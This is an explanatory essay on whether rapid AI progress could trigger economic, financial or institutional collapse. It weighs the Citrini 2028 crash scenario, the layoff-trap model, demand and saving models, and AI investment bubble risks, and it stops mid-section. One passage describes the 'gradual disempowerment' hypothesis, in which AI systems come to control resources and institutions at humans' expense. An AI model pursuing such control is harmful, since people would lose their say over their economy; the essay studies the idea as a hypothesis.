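# Could rapid AI progress cause economic or institutional collapse, and who would be best placed to withstand it?

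## What would an AI-driven collapse be, and why do some people expect one?

Since about 2025, a number of economists, investors and AI researchers have argued that rapid progress in artificial intelligence could go beyond harming particular trades and break systems that society depends on, such as wages, banks, public revenue and elections. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for those systems to adjust.

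In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Amodei had begun to describe the prospect differently. Two months later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). Both could be right, since McCrory was describing the record so far and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

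As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems can work as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do well outside programming. On GDPval, an OpenAI test built from time-consuming tasks in forty-four occupations, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than those of human professionals 83% of the time (Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). Stronger models have come out since. More than a billion people use AI, but Census Bureau figures show that only about a quarter of US businesses do. Economists use the word diffusion for a technology's spread into actual use, as distinct from what it can do. A hospital may own software that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does and still need two years to connect it to patient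 records, train the staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

### Institutions, collapse and disempowerment

An institution here means a lasting set of rules together with the bodies that keep them. Courts, tax systems, banks, elections and property law are examples. The rules part of this definition comes from the economist Douglass North, who described institutions in *Institutions* (1991) as the "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". In a Nobel lecture, North divided them into formal rules such as constitutions, informal norms, and the enforcement of both. Enforcement is the part that can vanish quickly. For example, a tax code can remain on the books unchanged when no one is left to collect taxes.

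A systemic collapse is a failure that spreads across an economy or a state until basic functions such as payments, wages, taxation or law enforcement stop working for most people. A big company's bankruptcy is not a systemic collapse unless it spreads in this way. The idea comes from finance. *Systemic Risk*, a definition from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, covers disruptions to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. Sebastian Poledna applies the term more widely, to any natural or human-made system in which a large part may stop working.

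Disempowerment is a different outcome, in which institutions keep running but most people lose the means to influence them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

### A ladder of outcomes

People often use "collapse" to describe events of very different severity. The mildest is a recession, a fall in output and employment across an economy. The boom in internet shares ended in March 2000. By 2002, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index had fallen by 76% and lost more than $5 trillion in value, according to Duke University. More than half of the listed internet companies went bankrupt or disappeared. The recession that came with the crash was still relatively mild. NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) says this was partly because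 debt had played a smaller part in that boom than in others.

When investors and households have borrowed heavily, falling prices can cause a financial crisis, in which lenders fail or stop lending. At the height of the 2007–2009 crisis, panicked market participants refused to make even routine transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023). Millions of people lost jobs or homes, but tax offices kept collecting taxes and courts kept hearing cases.

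An even worse outcome is the loss of state capacity, which is a government's ability to raise money, carry out decisions and enforce the law. A government lacks this capacity if, for example, it votes for an unemployment benefit but can't find or pay the unemployed. Albania lost much of its state capacity in 1997. Companies there had been running pyramid schemes, which pay high returns to early investors out of later investors' money. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis, 2000) puts the schemes' liabilities at almost half of GDP, and about two-thirds of the population had invested, according to the IMF (2000). When the schemes stopped paying, protests turned into the looting of military and police arms depots, according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Albania (May 1997)* (1997). Soldiers and police officers deserted, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.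 The government fell, and about 2,000 people died.

The lost savings explain only part of this, because the state was already weak. Jarvis found the direct economic effects surprisingly limited, with output falling by 7% in 1997 and growing by 8% the next year. But many Albanians believed that the ruling party had rigged the 1996 election, and the party had taken campaign money from the companies it should have been closing down. Public revenue had fallen from 23.9% of GDP in 1995 to 18.3% in 1996, and it fell again to 16.9% in 1997, the year of the riots. A stronger state might well have survived a financial loss on that scale, so knowing the size of an AI shock would not be enough to predict how far up this ladder a country would go.

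Unlike what happened in Albania, disempowerment could happen while businesses keep running normally. Kulveit and colleagues explain what people could lose with the example of buying coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because buyers have money, and buyers have money mainly because they do useful work. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of capital. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers and $60 of that goes to wages, its labour share is 60%, which is roughly Kulveit and colleagues' figure for the US over the past century. If machines did most of the work, the share might fall to 10% even if the café had as many customers as before.

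In the milder version, relative disempowerment, GDP grows and people may live comfortably on dividends or state payments, while AI systems direct a growing share of spending and investment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Courts and markets could stay open throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the hypothesis as a drift in which "institutions slowly cease to serve human interests". The hypothesis rests on argument alone, since no country has gone through such a drift, and even the most cruel states of the past needed people to work and fight for them.

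Of these outcomes, only the failure of a state and the worst kind of financial crisis would count as systemic collapse. The outcomes would also unfold differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes "decisive" failures, which cross a threshold and cascade faster than people can respond, from "accumulative" ones, which build up gradually. Its small-scale example of a decisive failure is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms reacting to one another cut the market's value by a trillion dollars in minutes. Disempowerment would be accumulative, and there might be no particular day on which anyone could say it had happened.

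### Two opposite routes

Some people who fear an AI-driven collapse think AI would cause it by working too well, and others by being unprofitable.

People who worry that AI will work too well fear displacement, the loss of a job or of paid tasks because AI does the work. Tawil, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, finds three premises behind this fear, all of which must hold: AI systems will be able to do the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions within a decade or sooner; employers will respond by laying off large numbers of people; and new jobs will not make up the loss. A supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant has fewer jobs, but total employment falls only if the savings do not create enough work elsewhere.

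Job losses could cause the wider economy to fail by reducing spending. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of any extra income that a person spends. If a cleaner would spend $90 of an extra $100 and a wealthy shareholder would spend $20, their propensities are 0.9 and 0.2. If $100 moves from the cleaner's wages to the shareholder's dividends, national income stays the same, but aggregate demand, the total spending in an economy by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers, falls by $70 unless someone else spends more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) builds a formal model on this difference between workers and owners. A widely read Citrini Research scenario for 2028 extends the argument to a stock-market crash, and Axios covers that scenario in *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026).

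The other fear is that investment in AI will not pay off. Duncan Weldon writes in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) that the largest cloud-computing companies look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP this year to 2.8% in 2028. If the profits do not come, investors lose their money, construction stops, and lenders may fail too. An essay from the LPE Project argues that this, not automation, is the true danger to American jobs. Goldman's researchers point out that investment in earlier technologies of this importance peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. That is limited comfort, because the collapse of the American railway bubble set off the Panic of 1873.

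Evidence that eases one of these fears can strengthen the other. Slow adoption of AI makes mass unemployment less likely, but it also raises the risk that data centres won't earn enough to repay their lenders.

The two routes can also combine, because a bust requires only that profits disappoint, which can happen even if the technology works well. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI is "probably a bubble" but that he also expects it to raise productivity significantly. NPR describes how a bust could lead firms to automate more jobs. Fierce price competition between AI companies would deprive their investors of returns while making AI cheaper for firms that want to replace staff, which firms tend to do in recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the share of Americans in the kinds of job threatened by earlier waves of automation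 fell between 1990 and 2017, and that 88% of the fall came in or close to a recession. It is unclear whether AI would repeat this pattern, since a downturn would also leave firms with less to spend on AI.

### The argument from speed

Either shock would be easier to absorb over fifty years than over five. Many of the people who expect serious trouble base that view more on how quickly AI will change things than on how much it will eventually change. They think disruption will come faster than laws, schools and safety nets can adapt.

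MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI's contribution matches that of human researchers, total effort would therefore rise sharply, and they think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. The estimate assumes that recent trends in computing power and efficiency continue until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards.

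To convey what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first moon landing comes in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states form within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy takes 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

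The argument depends on some things speeding up while others do not, because if everything sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. People would not think or learn ten times faster just because their machines did, and many public bodies keep fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century unfolds at its normal pace but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up, not that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

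Most of their examples concern weapons and high politics, but the reasoning also applies to jobs and public finance. A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, graduated in 2026 into a different market for junior staff. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the shift. North observed that institutions evolve incrementally. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" are doubtful because US policymakers did not do well at retraining or compensating workers who lost out to robots and foreign trade, and those shocks were slower than the one the alarmed now expect.

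The speed argument is weakest on diffusion, because slow institutions often delay a new technology as well as the response to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate rigid timetables with the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least fifteen days' public notice. In that case the timetable delayed the vaccine itself. Tawil's "patient" camp, which includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects errors, unreliability and the work of reorganising firms to spread displacement over several decades. The speed argument is strongest where firms can adopt AI without outside permission, as with office software, and much weaker where licences, courts or physical equipment slow adoption.

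### Where optimists and pessimists part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in the premises of each side's arguments. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests who appeared between 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular in the technology industry. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about AI and employment and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

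Forecasts accounted for 47.8% of the underlying disagreements, causal beliefs for 37.8%, current facts for 7.5% and values for 6.7%. Koçak and colleagues describe the divide as continuity versus rupture. Optimists point to the past, when automation moved people into other work and new occupations replaced old ones. Some pessimists reply that AI can automate thinking itself, so new work will not make up for the lost work this time. Others accept that the gains will come but expect a few people to keep them.

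The sample is narrow. For most of those eight years, podcast guests also had little hard data on AI and jobs to argue about, which may partly explain why facts mattered so little. Only 37% of the opposed pairs contradicted each other. In the rest, a speaker could have held both conclusions, for instance that AI will make society richer and that it will take away many clerks' livelihoods.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they contradict each other about what will follow. Altman expects the transition to leave society better off and sees no cause for concern, whereas Dalio thinks the losses will not correct themselves and calls for an emergency plan. Evidence can in principle settle whether the job losses correct themselves and whether the gains spread. The two men also have a moral disagreement, which evidence cannot settle,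 about what is owed to people harmed by a change that is beneficial on average.

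## Could layoffs caused by AI destroy the demand that firms depend on?

When a firm replaces staff with software, the businesses where those staff spent their wages lose customers. The best-known account of where this might lead is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which most readers know as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The investment research firm published it on 22 February 2026 in the form of a memo to investors, dated June 2028, that looks back on a crash. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", though Citrini's James Van Geelen had been warning of a white-collar recession since at least April 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

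### From the first layoffs to a crash

The trouble starts in software. By 2026, coding agents are good enough that a corporate customer can threaten to build its own version of a product, so suppliers have to cut prices to keep the contract. Software companies also tend to charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The suppliers then lay off staff too and spend the savings on AI to maintain their output. Other companies with large office payrolls then do the same.

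Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. In the scenario, AI purchases keep growing even after consumers cut their spending, because companies fund them by cutting payroll, and the companies under most pressure have the strongest reason to replace employees with AI.

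Household spending falls next. A product manager on $180,000 a year loses the job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. When enough people do the same, existing drivers earn less too. High earners live off their savings for two or three quarters, so the damage shows up late in the statistics. Citrini estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without) by 3% to 4%. That looks high, because white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending in the essay, so a 2% loss spread evenly among them would remove 1.5% at most. The drop would reach 3% to 4% only if the best-paid lost their jobs first or people still in work saved more out of fear, both of which happen in the scenario.

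Meanwhile, consumers' own AI agents constantly compare prices. Delivery apps lose customers who used to order out of habit, insurers lose the extra premiums they earned when people renewed without shopping around, and card companies lose fees of 2% to 3% per purchase. By the second quarter of 2027, the US is in recession.

In Citrini's scenario, the recession becomes a financial crisis through private credit, which means loans from investment funds instead of banks. Citrini puts the market at more than $2.5 trillion in 2026, with a meaningful share lent to software companies on the assumption that their subscribers would keep paying. In September 2027 one of these companies, the customer-service firm Zendesk, breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and the lenders mark it down to 58 cents on the dollar. The loss would be about $2.1 billion, less than a thousandth of the market, so it matters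 mainly because it suggests that similar loans are overvalued. Fund managers have placed many of these loans with life insurers that they own, and those insurers hold ordinary people's retirement savings. Regulators order the insurers to hold more capital against the loans, the insurers can't raise it on decent terms, and share prices crash in November 2027.

In Citrini's scenario, the damage reaches mortgages last. American households owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly their current incomes for up to thirty years. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year and more borrowers with excellent credit records are late with payments. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 38% below its peak of October 2026. The scenario does not include a full mortgage crisis, but Citrini expects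 the fall in shares to approach 57% if one follows. A couple who bought a $1 million home with the usual 20% deposit owe $800,000, and after the essay's 11% fall they could still sell for $890,000 and repay the bank. Forced sales would have to push prices down a good deal further before lenders took large losses.

### The market's reaction

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index fell 800 points. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, says the essay may have played a role and compares the episode to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (Smith, 2026) notes that software and finance shares fell, including those of many companies Citrini had named. IBM's shares fell about 13% that day, according to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026).

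It is hard to say how much of this the essay caused. Smith links IBM's fall to an announcement by Anthropic that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. The Supreme Court had also just declared most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and Trump had responded with new ones. Smith thinks analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had probably thought about AI before a blogger mentioned those companies, and suspects that traders panicked as a group. The episode is evidence that investors were nervous, but it is weak evidence about whether the chain of events would happen.

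### Which links the critics break

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, replied within days, and Fortune (2026) reported the reply on 26 February. Citadel's first argument was about the speed of adoption. The use of new technologies usually follows an S-curve: it grows slowly at first, accelerates, then levels off as the remaining users have less to gain. In early 2026 the share of Americans who used AI at work every day was fairly stable, and job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. This is a good argument against Citrini's dates but a weaker one against the mechanism, because an S-curve has a steep middle, and its shape alone doesn't show when the steep part will begin or how high the curve will go.

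Citadel Securities also argues that if firms automated as fast as Citrini imagines, they would bid up the price of chips and electricity until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks, and replacement would then stop. Such shortages could slow the spiral considerably. But in the scenario, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or $2,400 a year. The agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the company had a reason to rehire. Whether limited computing power protects jobs therefore depends on how fast demand for it grows compared with how fast the amount needed for each task falls.

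Citrini writes of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. Citadel replies that this is impossible, because national accounts record every unit of output as something that consumers, investors, governments or foreigners bought. (Unsold stock counts as investment.) If measured output rises, measured spending must rise too, so the economy can't boom while demand collapses. This accounting identity doesn't rule out a slump, because firms that can't sell their goods produce less, and output and spending then fall together. It held throughout the Great Depression. In Citrini's scenario real GDP falls from early 2027, so Citadel's objection doesn't apply from then on.

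Citadel concludes that AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if adoption speeds up sharply, AI replaces nearly all labour, governments do nothing, new investment absorbs almost none of the extra profits, and computing power grows without limit. That may be about right for a permanent slump, but much weaker conditions could cause a severe recession. In Citrini's scenario, for example, unemployment is 10.2%, so about nine in ten people in the labour force still have work.

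Krugman disputes the link between layoffs and lower total spending. He argues that people who lose from AI will spend less, but if AI makes firms more productive it will also lower prices, leaving everyone else with more money to spend on other things. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended. Krugman's point applies to the company in Citrini's example, which cuts $30 million from its payroll and pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers, who in turn pay staff, builders and shareholders. The other $15 million goes to customers through lower prices or to shareholders through higher profits. The argument is strongest against Citrini's passage on shopping agents, since every dollar that a card company loses in fees stays with a shopper or a shopkeeper.

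Lower costs from AI do less to support demand if firms don't pass them on to customers. An essay from the business school Chicago Booth contrasts two outcomes. If a few AI companies dominate, they can charge their business customers so much that only the AI companies and their investors benefit. If many similar models compete, AI stays cheap, firms that use it can cut prices and expand, and workers living off their savings can buy more with them.

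Krugman allows one exception, in which the losers are so deep in debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. AI could then cause a recession, but Krugman sees no evidence for this. Citrini's argument about software loans and mortgages concerns exactly such debts, and neither critic examines the loans or the insurers that hold them. The replies therefore seriously weaken Citrini's timetable and the idea that lost wages simply vanish, but the financial part of Citrini's argument still depends on how much the losers owe and to whom.

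### Why firms might automate too much anyway

One puzzle in the scenario is why companies would lay off workers if they could all foresee the resulting slump. Smith complains that Citrini uses no explicit model, which makes its assumptions hard to identify. *The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, provides one.

Their model has N identical firms that sell to the same customers, some of whom are the firms' own workers. Each firm decides what share of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker who loses the job spends less, so the firms together lose ℓ in revenue. Because the firms share the market equally, the one that made the layoff loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

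Suppose the wage is $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so s is $70. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, and those laid off recover 30% of their old income from new jobs or benefits. Each layoff then reduces a worker's income by $70 and the industry's sales by half that amount, so ℓ is $35.

Firms don't automate everything at once, because some jobs are harder to hand over than others. The model captures this with a friction k, here set at 100. When a firm has already automated a share a of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs an extra k × a dollars. The first job costs almost nothing to convert, and a firm that is halfway through pays $50 for the next. It stops when this cost has eaten up what it gains, which gives:

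Share each firm chooses = (s − ℓ/N) / k

A cartel of all the firms would count the whole loss of demand:

Share best for all firms = (s − ℓ) / k

With these numbers, the cartel would automate (70 − 35)/100, or 35% of jobs. With five competing firms, each would bear only $7 of the $35 in lost demand and would automate 63%. With very many firms, each would ignore the lost demand and automate 70%.

| | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income per original job |
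|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | $0 | $100 |
| Best for all firms together | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| Five competing firms | 63% | +$2.21 | $55.90 |
| Very many firms | 70% | $0 | $51 |

In the last row, firms have spent heavily on AI, workers have lost almost half their income, and profits are back where they started. Workers and owners would both be better off at 35%, so Falk and Tsoukalas treat the excess as waste rather than a transfer from workers to owners.

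Promising to hold back wouldn't help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. In the simplest case, conversion costs nothing and AI is only a little cheaper than people. If AI costs $70, each automated job saves the firm $30 but destroys $35 of demand, a loss the five firms share equally. If all five automate everything, each loses $5 per job. If only one firm holds back, it loses $28 because it suffers from its rivals' layoffs and saves nothing. If only one firm automates, it gains $23. Every firm therefore automates, whatever it expects the others to do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

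The authors propose a tax on each automated job, equal to the damage that automating it does to the firm's rivals. With five firms, the tax is four-fifths of $35, or $28. Each firm then weighs $70 − $28 − $7 = $35 against the cost of conversion and stops automating at 35%. The government would need to know how much each firm automates, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad, as the authors acknowledge.

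Most of the usual alternatives do less in this model. A universal basic income (an equal payment to everyone) puts more money into the market, but neither it nor a tax on profits changes what a firm gains from the next layoff. An agreement among four of the five firms would lower their automation rate to 42%, while the fifth would stay at 63%. Giving workers all of the profits, which no owner would do voluntarily, would lower the rate from 63% to about 58%. Retraining helps more. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their income, ℓ would fall to $10, and the five firms would automate 68%, compared with the 60% that would be best for them collectively.

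### How much depends on the assumptions

The model shows that firms may automate too much, but not that this would cause the economy to collapse. In the basic version, every firm keeps producing the same quantity, and weaker spending only lowers the price. Buyers benefit from cheaper goods, and measuring income in dollars leaves this out. Falk and Tsoukalas concede this when they discuss more productive AI.

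The result in the last row of the table also depends on the numbers. Profits end up where they began because the $70 saved on each automated job is twice the $35 of lost demand. If AI cost $10 instead of $30, very many firms would automate 90% of jobs and each would gain $9 per original job. If they acted together, they would automate 55% and gain about $15. Firms do worst when AI costs about $65. The $35 saved on each automated job then only offsets the lost demand, so very many firms would lose what they spend on converting jobs, about $6 per original job.

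Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their own assumptions. Their basic model fixes wages, but unemployment tends to push wages down, which reduces firms' incentive to automate. If the wage fell from $100 to $60, the saving per job would drop to $30, and the five firms would automate about 26% of jobs instead of 63%. That is still nearly three times the 9% that would be best for the firms as a group at that wage. Lower wages would also be a poor remedy for workers, who would keep their jobs by accepting much less pay.

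New kinds of work matter more because they can reverse the result. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, each layoff would add to demand. Most of that benefit would go to the firm's rivals, so firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation. The authors think building data centres and power plants could have this effect, but they note that workers displaced in earlier episodes suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

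The problem gets worse if AI also raises output per job. Each firm expands to try to take customers from its rivals, but because they all expand, no firm's market share changes. Letting new firms enter doesn't solve the problem, because with more firms, each bears a smaller share of the lost demand. A basic income could add to the excess automation by raising profits and attracting new firms.

The paper argues that its simplifications, such as modeling one industry and one period, mostly understate the danger, since layoffs in one industry also hurt sales in others. That is a fair point, but a single-industry model also leaves out the money that owners spend elsewhere and the $30 that goes to AI suppliers, both of which are revenue for someone in the wider economy.

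### Can owners' spending replace workers' spending?

In the worked example, each automated job saves the owners $70 and reduces spending on the industry's products by $35. If the owners spent half of their $70 on those products, they would replace the lost spending. More generally, Falk and Tsoukalas show that total demand holds up if owners spend at least ℓ/s of what they save on wages. Five firms facing conversion costs would still automate about 58% of jobs, so some excess automation would remain, but it would no longer reduce total demand.

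However, wealthy people usually spend much less than half of an extra dollar and save or invest the rest. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay by the economist Alex Imas, illustrates how demand could then fall short, using an imaginary island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, because fish is cheaper. When machines take over the coconuts as well, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

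Imas turns the island into a small model. Workers receive 60% of national income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so households spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also buy 38 units' worth of goods whatever they earn. Total output is then 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, the average drops to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30%, but people already own most of what they want, so the purchases they make regardless of income rise only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce more than ever.

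The result depends almost entirely on that figure of 40. In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of income falls by ten percentage points, from 56% to 46%. A ten-point fall in Imas's model, from 60% to 50%, cuts output by 11% if basic purchases rise to 40. If people instead respond to a 30% fall in prices by buying proportionately more, their basic purchases rise to about 54, and output grows by around 20%. The same fall in labour's share can therefore accompany a recession or a boom, depending on how much more people buy when prices fall.

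When some goods get cheaper, people don't buy much more of them. The real price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people don't light their houses 40,000 times as brightly. Once they had enough light, they went on to buy other things, such as air conditioning, foreign holidays and video games. Citadel Securities makes the same point using John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would bring a fifteen-hour working week within about a century. Productivity rose as Keynes expected, but people used most of the gain to consume more rather than to work less.

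Owners can also invest what they don't spend, and building a data centre or a factory creates demand just as a restaurant meal does. When Imas adds investment to the simple version of the model, savings push interest rates down until firms want to borrow all the money, unless rates reach a floor first. In the extreme case where labour's share falls to 5%, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep the economy at its old size. If investment can't rise that far, output settles at about 37% of its old level. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 2.8% of US GDP in 2028, which would fill only a small part of that gap. A ten-point fall in the labour share would leave a much smaller gap.

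Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. For it to shrink, labour's share of income would have to collapse faster than even aggressive forecasts imply, the rich would have to run out of things they want, and governments would have to do nothing. Weaker demand could still keep growth well below what technologists predict. Imas adds that GDP is a poor measure of the harm, since millions of people could lose their livelihoods while total output kept rising.

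Ownership affects whether automation raises or lowers consumption, even in an economy where prices adjust freely and a shortage of demand can't arise. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares long-run outcomes under two sets of conditions. In the first, automation hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining harder, renders old equipment obsolete and enriches a narrow group of owners. Consumption and the stock of capital then end up lower than they would with no automation. Both end up higher in the second, where productivity gains are larger, ownership is broader and less equipment becomes obsolete. Using data on AI adoption, wages, share ownership and spending habits, Bayraktar places the US close to the boundary between the two. The harsh case is a deliberate stress test, and its result depends heavily on its assumptions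 about retraining. When AI helps people move up to skilled work, consumption rises substantially.

### When there is too little saving

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) worry about too little saving rather than too little demand. Workers' savings help pay for the machines, so automation that cuts wages too quickly could undermine its own financing. "Breakaway" is their term for the point at which savings from capital and AI income cover the whole cost of maintaining the system and automating further.

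Whether automation cuts off its own funding depends largely on whether the wages workers lose become income for the owners of AI, and on how much further automation costs. Suppose owners of capital and AI earn $60 billion a year and save 30% of it, while workers earn $40 billion and save 10%. Owners then save $18 billion and workers $4 billion, so if the next year of automation costs $20 billion, it needs some of the workers' savings. If wages then fall to $10 billion and the owners' income stays the same, total savings drop to $19 billion, which is too little. If the lost wages go to the owners of AI instead, the owners save $27 billion and can fund the automation alone. In Edhan and Hellman's benchmark, the last tasks are the most expensive to automate. With a constant pace of progress, the next step costs five times as much when 90% of tasks are automated as when half are.

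In the model, AI that is less productive than the people it replaces lowers total output, but it can still bring breakaway closer if enough income shifts from workers to the owners of AI. Automation could keep paying for itself while shrinking the economy. Workers wouldn't necessarily be destitute, since AI can also make the remaining human work more valuable. Total labour income may fall because fewer jobs remain, even as average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

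Thrifty owners cause the slump on Imas's island but keep automation going in Edhan and Hellman's model, so a single economy is unlikely to suffer from both problems at once. Edhan and Hellman's model can't show whether anyone would buy the output, because output in the model depends only on the available capital, labour and AI. Wossnig's simulation of taxes and ownership, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), has the same limitation. In it, the economy always produces as much as it can and investment absorbs whatever people save. These assumptions make a demand recession impossible, so the simulation's results are not evidence against one.

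### What a central bank could do

Citrini's memo claims that interest-rate cuts would address the financial crisis but not its cause, since cheaper loans don't make human work scarce again. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. But in their model, a central bank can turn that slump into a boom by cutting rates. Cheaper borrowing can't restore the product manager's old job, but it can raise spending elsewhere and create other jobs. The largest omission from both Citrini's spiral and the layoff trap is a central bank that can restore demand.

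Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles for central banks. In the short run, AI makes it harder to keep inflation low and employment high at the same time. Later, weak demand may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver because savers could hold cash instead.

Beyond that point the government would have to give people money directly. Imas favours a public investment fund, like the Alaska Permanent Fund, that gives everyone a stake in the growing income from capital, and thinks it would discourage innovation less than a tax on AI companies. In Citrini's scenario Congress is debating something similar in 2028, with federal revenue 12% below forecast. The US can still borrow and spend in its own currency, so it could send out the money before settling how to tax the new profits. In the scenario it doesn't, because the parties can't agree on what to do.

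## Could the AI investment boom end in a financial crisis?

A slump could also start among the companies building AI, if customers pay too little to cover the cost of the data centres. The five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, according to *Progress and peril* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. This spending is outpacing their earnings, so some have started to borrow. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that hyperscalers now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, up from less than 1% in 2024.

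The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, within Goldman Sachs's range for the peaks of earlier technology booms.

### Why rivals may overspend together

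The BIS thinks companies may be investing too much because they expect only a few of them to dominate the market. Its economists model this as a contest in which companies spend to compete for a payoff.

The simplest textbook model of a contest shows how competition can lead companies to invest most of what they stand to earn. Suppose AI will eventually bring in $1 trillion after running costs, and five companies will divide it in proportion to what each invests. Each does best by investing $160 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $800 billion, and each makes a profit of $40 billion. If all five invested half as much, each would still get a fifth of the trillion, and its profit would triple to $120 billion. But if one of them went back to $160 billion, it would take a third of the market and make $173 billion. An agreement to invest less would therefore be hard to keep,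 even if competition law allowed it.

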